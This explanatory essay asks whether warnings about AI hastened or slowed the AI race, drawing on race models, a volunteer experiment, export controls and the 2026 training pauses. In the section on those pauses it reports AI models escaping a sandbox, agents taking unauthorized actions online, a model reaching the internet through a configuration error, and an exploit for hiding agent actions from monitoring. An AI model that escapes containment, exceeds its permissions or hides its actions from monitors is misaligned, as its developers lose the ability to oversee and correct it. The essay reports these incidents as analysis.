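| Nobody's capability | $\mu/(en)$ | 0% | 60% |
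| Only its own capability, $x$ | $x/(en-e+1)$ | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over second place, divided by $e$ | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 42% when they learn each other's capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. If the teams know only their own capabilities, a weak team takes more risks because it probably can't win otherwise. In this model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's capabilities, including their own. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, a leader that can see its rivals' capabilities may be safer than one that knows only its own.

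The dangerous information here is how far rivals have got. Every team already knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting safety, so it would learn nothing new from a warning that AI is dangerous. It would learn more from a demonstration such as ChatGPT, which shows competitors how far a developer has got. Some warnings also reveal a developer's progress. When Anthropic explained why it was holding back Mythos Preview, it told other developers what its model could do.

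In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. Today developers publish test scores and the lead changes hands often, which is much closer to the case in which teams know everyone's capability and the leader is only slightly ahead. The model predicts the most pressure to cut safety in that second case.

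Warnings could also make the race more dangerous by bringing in more teams or making them more hostile to each other. In the example, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in every row. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers that chance from 33% to 19% when they know only their own capabilities, and from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's. Talk of a rival's victory as a calamity, for instance when the rival is another country, would increase enmity and so raise the risk.

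But the model has a fixed number of teams and a fixed level of enmity, so we can't use it to test whether warnings change either. Cutting safety helps a team beat its rivals in the model, which includes the chance of disaster but not the date when AI arrives. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A team that expected to survive a rival's disaster would have more reason to let the rival take the risk.

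### Warnings that rivals don't believe

So far the competitors have taken the danger as given, but in practice they often hear about it from each other. A developer that warns its rivals to slow down would benefit if they did.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing labs, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each lab has to decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab may demand very strong evidence of danger before starting the project, because doing so could lose it its position in the race. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that something stays in its old state after conditions have changed, and here the labs keep racing after a compelling warning.

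A lab can make this worse by disclosing only the evidence that makes the danger look severe. The rival then has reason to distrust even the accurate evidence the lab shares. A warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify it independently.

By this reasoning, the warning about Mythos Preview should have been more credible than the one about GPT-2, because some outside companies could test Mythos. A lab that is far ahead may also discover a danger first, but its rivals are then the least able to verify it and have the most to gain from catching up.

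In this account, distrust stops a warning from slowing the race but doesn't make anyone go faster. A warning would speed up the race only if the rival also learned something useful from it, such as that a certain capability is possible. The model also includes only two labs, both already racing, so it leaves out the investors, governments and potential founders who might react to the same warning.

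Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes a model in which being better able to check on rivals can discourage companies from being the first to stop racing. A company that can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped can keep going until it has confirmation. This effect occurs at moderate levels of trust and ends once detection is fast enough to make an agreement enforce itself. At low levels of trust, the companies in the model always race until disaster. Warnings that accuse competitors of recklessness might lower trust, even if the accusations are true.

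### More companies and more money

If warnings do attract founders and investors, their effect on the race also depends on what more companies and more money would do to it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in "doom", the paper's term.

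When the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that they do so because a catastrophe would affect them "whether they're in the market or not". Each is like the company in the entry example that puts $\Delta d$ at zero.

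It also suggests why the heads of AI companies warn about AI while building it. They may sincerely prefer a slower race but gain little by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita said that companies may support regulation because rules that apply to everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. So a chief executive's warning could be a real request for rules, even if it also helps the company raise money.

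Unlike most of these models, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model includes when AGI arrives. In it, giving each company more resources always brings the expected date forward, so a warning that attracts investment would speed up development. With few competitors, extra resources can also make AGI safer because companies spend some of them on safety. Above the critical market size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

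The result about more companies assumes that they share a fixed pool of resources. But after ChatGPT the pool grew enormously, and new companies such as xAI and Thinking Machines Lab brought in their own money. The companies in the model also start out believing that AGI would be immensely valuable and might be catastrophic, so the model doesn't show how a warning would change the mind of someone who had never considered either possibility.

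Economists don't agree that more competitors make a race more reckless. Polborn (2025), one of the three co-authors, found in an earlier model that extra players reduce recklessness, and that the main danger comes from having at least two players. He also found that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. If so, a warning that persuades every developer except the most reckless one may achieve very little.

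Models also disagree about what happens when one company holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competitors don't slow down, because each still gains as much from speeding up. Each lab in the model bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, three competing labs get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months. The exact numbers depend on the calibration, but the gap shows how much labs could gain from a rule that binds all of them, even if no single lab can slow the race by itself.

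Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing about rivals makes the race more dangerous, but the teams learn only how strong their rivals are. Gan's labs share the discoveries themselves, so no lab can get ahead by making one. An announcement that a model is dangerously powerful, without the method behind it, is closer to the situation in *Racing to the Precipice*, because it shows competitors that they are behind without helping them catch up.

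### A race between volunteers

These models all depend on assumptions about how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited volunteers online and paired them to act as companies developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, and 44% of the participants were from South Africa.

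In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

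Unsafe choices also created a risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The payoffs gave players a reason to take risks. Suppose a race in the 90% group lasts nine rounds, the average length. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 each. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and has an expected payoff of 99. But if both always choose Unsafe, they tie, each with a 90% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of only about 7.

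Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% risk groups, and found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later. After accounting for the course of the race, they found that the two higher-risk groups chose Unsafe somewhat less often than the 10% group from the second round on, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

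The rival's previous move mattered more. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, $p=0.002$). Position in the race mattered too, but less clearly. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, $p=0.048$). This effect was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The estimates even imply that players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. So the evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking is stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

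Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. They also had no group without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken on their own. (The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, helped fund the research.)

If AI developers behave like these volunteers, telling them that their rivals are cutting corners might speed them up more than telling them about the danger slows them down. The pause letter contained both messages, but the labs already knew about each other's products, so its complaint about a race can't have surprised them much.

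The volunteers risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the competitors who had been careful. The volunteers also received no warning during the race. A more direct test would make one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings, and warn a random half of the pairs about this risk. If Tan's basic model is right, the warning shouldn't change how often players choose Unsafe. If the warned players choose it more often, it would help to ask them whether they thought the prize had become more valuable or expected their rival to panic.

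## Did the alarm also slow AI, and would silence have done better?

Warnings may have delayed some AI development as well as speeding some up. Since 2023 governments have founded institutes and passed laws, and developers have stopped some of their own training runs. Any of these steps could slow AI, but a step does so only if it makes some capability arrive later.

### Institutes, summits and laws

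Britain's summit on AI safety has the clearest link to the warnings of 2023. It was held at Bletchley Park that November, five months after the extinction statement. The governments there, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up safety institutes, which test new models, often before release. Neither institute can forbid a developer to train or release a model. Before either institute existed, OpenAI had spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4, so a few weeks of government testing probably fit into time developers would have taken anyway.

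Joe Biden's order on AI came out the same week as the summit and was closer to what the pause letter had asked for. It required developers to report their largest training runs, and officials began work on watermarks for AI content. But the order did not limit the size of a training run, and Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety-testing bill, in 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy that law and keeps a different one "for real". Writing an extra document takes some staff time but doesn't delay training.

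### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government did once take an advanced model off the market, through export controls. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from the company's Mythos-class models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the ban extended to "foreign national Anthropic employees", some of whom had helped create the models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone. Sureka, summarizing the Financial Times for a traders' website, reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding about security.

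Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politicians were too slow. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

The administration's stated reason for the order was that people could use the models to find and exploit flaws in software. If that was the real reason, Anthropic's own warnings probably contributed to the order, since the company had been making the same point since April, when it called Mythos Preview too dangerous to distribute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote that Anthropic had contributed to public anxieties about these models. But EFF also saw the order as the latest step in a feud over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and for spying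 on Americans. If the feud was the real motive, the warnings mainly gave officials an excuse.

The order stopped people from using the models, but its effect on development is harder to judge. Keeping foreign staff away from the newest models could have slowed Anthropic's research, and losing foreign customers would have left it less money for training. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) described a financial threat to the whole American industry, because investors value Anthropic and OpenAI on the assumption that they can sell their best models worldwide. Some of Anthropic's foreign customers might also have turned to Chinese models, which would have helped its competitors.

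The ban was also a clumsy safety measure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called export controls "very poorly suited" to the purpose because they kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defense, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The ban didn't last, and by 9 November Anthropic had released newer versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog. If warnings helped cause this order, they interrupted sales for a while, but there is no sign that they set the technology back by much.

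### The training pauses of 2026

The 2023 pause letter asked labs to stop some of their training for at least six months. OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some training in the second half of 2026, but never for that long.

| Pause | What stopped | Stated trigger | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and the start of its largest planned run | An unreleased model escaped its test environment | Yes, the large run began on 28 August |
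| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning | Agents took unauthorized actions on the internet | Yes, after several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model got limited internet access | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | No, the run is due to start in January |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

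Incidents set off the first three pauses. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI acted after a model got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Two weeks later Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported much the same about Anthropic. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails. The company had warned about AI for years without planning to pause, but it paused some training after its agents broke out.

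OpenAI's September pause was also a response to a technical fault, a configuration error that a research model had used to reach the internet. OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet, set teams of its own agents to find ways out, and fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Engineers unconcerned about extinction risk might have done the same. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to stop.

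Warnings could still have made the pauses more likely. Managers who have spent ten years hearing that AI might escape human control will probably take an escape more seriously than managers who haven't. The pauses can't confirm this, though, because the incidents alone are enough to explain them.

### Amodei's essays and a six-week delay

On 12 September, after the summer's break-ins, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI matched the promise. thezvi reports that the labs have since given evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can find serious problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research,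 two AI safety organizations, found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. But evaluators slow development only if the company stops to deal with what they find.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). This is better evidence that worry about AI can slow a developer down than the earlier pauses were.

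But Anthropic was also worried about theft. When it disclosed the delay in its share prospectus a month earlier, it said the reason was to protect its weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Any company with a product this valuable would want to do the same. We also don't know whether public warnings contributed to the delay, since Anthropic's managers could have acted on their own fears without them.

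Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when the run begins. The blogger accepts that something was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic's products kept coming out on schedule.

Even if the delay is real and lasts six weeks, it would put off the next advance in AI by that long only if no rival was going to match Anthropic's model within those six weeks. If a rival was going to match it four weeks after its original release date, the advance would come four weeks late, and if a rival was going to get there first, the advance would not be delayed at all. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also frees Anthropic's researchers and chips for other work, some of which may improve the model.

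Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it can keep using the previous one. If, for illustration, researchers work 90% as fast with the old model as with the new one, they lose about a day and a half of progress over the 14 days. A law could slow progress more. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and none of them would then lose ground to an American rival by waiting.

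According to thezvi, he nonetheless calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. The chief executive who now warns most often about AI has therefore not accepted the 2023 pause letter's demand.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement came after the summer's hacks and two weeks after Amodei's first essay, so we can't tell from the timing which of them influenced it, if either did.

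On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the purpose of the talks was for the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

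None of this limits how large a model either country can train or how soon. At the same gathering, Trump spoke against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department tightened controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Those controls could slow China's AI more than anything in the dialogue. The alert channel may still make a race less dangerous, though not slower, by giving each government a way to find out that a strange event is an accident and not an attack.

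### Do warnings frighten investors away?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, thinks that talk of catastrophe discourages investment. On a podcast in January 2026, he said that when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). By September he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and said that the leaders who talk about it must have ulterior motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

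Many critics of Anthropic also suspect its motives, but they think the same talk brings money in. Both views can be right about different investors. A warning might attract a venture fund that wants to back the next major technology and put off a family with savings to protect. But on average, a given warning makes venture funds invest more, less, or about the same, so both views can't be right about the main effect on that group.

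Huang doesn't seem to have settled on one side. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Hype Is Fueling Fear* reports that in another interview he told people who want to "warn the world about the incredible capabilities of this technology" that they had already succeeded. He was treating the warnings as publicity for what AI can do, as the critics do.

Capital spending at the big technology companies was still rising fast in 2026, so investors don't seem to have been frightened off. Spending might have grown even faster without the warnings, and Huang could be right to that extent. But his company sold the chips, so he had a reason to dislike anything that made buyers hesitate.

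Anthropic's share price isn't a good test of how investors judged Amodei's delay. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, and Tech Trenches concluded that investors hadn't seen the six weeks as a cost. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes. Their buying could have prevented a fall that the essay would otherwise have caused.

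Huang's second complaint is easier to believe. Landymore's *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI* quotes him as saying on the podcast that "Doomer messages causes policy", and that policy may affect the industry. Many of the people who give the warnings hope it will, but so far the resulting policy has rarely forced anyone to stop training.

### The case for keeping quiet

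In a 2011 paper on the dangers of information, Nick Bostrom described an attention hazard, which is harm that comes from drawing attention to an idea even though it is already public. He imagined an enemy with countless ways to do damage, who learns where to look because the defenders keep discussing viruses. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri described a similar real case in a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul. He wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

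An attention hazard is largest when few people are already paying attention to the subject. In 2010, respectable scientists hardly mentioned AGI, so a warning could lead an ambitious person to a field they would otherwise have missed. By the time of the pause letter, ChatGPT was famous, and few investors needed the letter to become aware of AI. The letter's effect on politicians is harder to judge, because they had heard of AI by then but had not decided how much it mattered.

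Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how a warning about AI can go wrong in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. In his example, you want to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing that AI could be powerful, so you start there. But that claim is also easier to understand, and the friend accepts only that part of the argument and rushes to make sure the right people build AI first.

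Karnofsky would say that the friend has adopted the "competition" frame, which focuses on who builds powerful AI. In the "caution" frame, everyone can lose if people build it in a hurry. People who focus on competition want to fund the right laboratory and treat rival countries as adversaries, while people who focus on caution want less money for AI research and more trust between the great powers. Karnofsky sees some merit in both frames but expects people to overrate competition, especially in national security circles, where officials are used to asking who is ahead. He wrote that he had seen his story play out in several important cases, but he gave no examples, so nobody can check them.

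He decided against giving up on spreading messages altogether, though he was tempted to. He also disagreed with the argument that raising awareness had so far done more harm than good by drawing investment into AI.

Some early advocates were slow to approach the general public. For most of its history, Yudkowsky's institute focused on research and on finding talented people to do it, and it made public communication a priority only after ChatGPT. Few people would probably have listened earlier. But advocates who speak mainly to gifted programmers and rich technology investors are reaching the people most able to start an AI company.

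### The case against silence

Many people defend the warnings of 2023 by saying that the race had already started. The dates support this for the big companies, which limits how much silence could have helped, though the warnings could still have sped up the race.

Campaigners for a treaty have a different reason to speak. A treaty would require governments to give up something they want, and elected politicians seldom do that for a danger their voters have never heard of. Some of these campaigners accept that their work may persuade another government to build AI, and think the chance of a treaty is worth that risk. Even some supporters of a treaty have doubted that it would delay AI by more than a few years.

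Private warnings to officials and scientists have a bad record in AI, though Karnofsky mentions a possible model for them in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the risk of war. Elon Musk invested in DeepMind after his lunch with Demis Hassabis. The idea that AGI would give its first owner a lasting strategic advantage reached Biden's officials largely through specialists and reports rather than mass campaigns. An advocate who gave up public letters but kept meeting investors and security officials would be keeping the riskier of the two activities.

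The other objection to silence is moral. If AI might kill people, they have a claim to know about it, and experts who hide the danger are making a decision for everyone else. But the duty to tell the truth about AI's dangers doesn't require experts to campaign about them. A researcher can answer honestly when a journalist asks about the risk and never organize an open letter.

Silence would also have been very hard to arrange. Hundreds of people signed the extinction statement, and any of them could have spoken alone. If the most careful had kept quiet, the public would have heard about AI mainly from companies selling it and from people who wanted their country to win, and almost nobody would have offered an alternative to seeing AI as a competition. Bostrom also noticed that when people find out somebody is hiding an idea, they tend to assume it is valuable.

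### Choosing the words

Karnofsky's answer was to change what people say. He thought it risky to tell people only that AI is important and coming soon, or only that it is dangerous, because "dangerous" suggests "powerful". He preferred to warn that an AI could harm the people who built it, because that gives nobody a reason to build it first. He also wanted people to understand that an AI may behave well only while someone is watching, and that developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it.

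Tan's model of two competitors can show why the wording matters. Suppose deploying AGI costs 5, the follower gets a quarter of its value, the chance of safety is 50% and a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000. By Tan's formula, each competitor then wants to go first once AGI is worth more than 20. The table shows what happens when a message changes one of these beliefs. (The numbers are made up.)

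| Message | Belief that changes | Value at which competitors deploy |
|---|---|---|
| No message | None | 20 |
| "A catastrophe would be worse than you think" | Loss doubles to 2,000 | 20 |
| "AGI will be decisive for whoever builds it first" | Follower gets nothing | 10 |
| "AGI is dangerous in the wrong hands" | Rival's AGI is one point less likely to be safe | Any value, even zero |
| "AGI is dangerous to whoever builds it" | Chance of safety falls to 25% for both | 40 |

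Only the last message, that AGI usually goes wrong, makes competitors wait longer, because it makes them doubt that their own AGI would work. A message about the size of the catastrophe doesn't raise that doubt. Listeners also have to believe that the message about AGI going wrong applies to them. A founder who thinks it is true only of other people's AGI will instead hear a warning about AGI in the wrong hands.

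In the model, the better message only delays competitors. If they think the value of AGI is doubling every year, raising the threshold from 20 to 40 delays them by one year.

The extinction statement does poorly by Karnofsky's standards. It names a danger and ranks it with nuclear war, but doesn't explain how AI would cause it or who would lose control, so a general could read it as describing a weapon. The pause letter does better because it describes AI systems that nobody can reliably control, "not even their creators", although it also says that AI is becoming competitive with humans.

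Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested related wordings in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published the next year as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. One group read a nationalist message about staying ahead in AI, another read about the risks of an arms race with China, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a fourth got no message. Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid a dangerous race. People who had read about the risks of a race favored cooperation over military investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally.

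This suggests that a warning about racing can push ordinary people toward the caution frame. But the message was about the danger of a race, not AI turning on its makers. The survey also came four years before ChatGPT and didn't include the people Karnofsky worried about most. A better test would be to give national security officials the same description of a powerful AI system, then tell half of them that it would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage and the other half that its builders couldn't control it. Each group would then be asked how much they would spend on building one.
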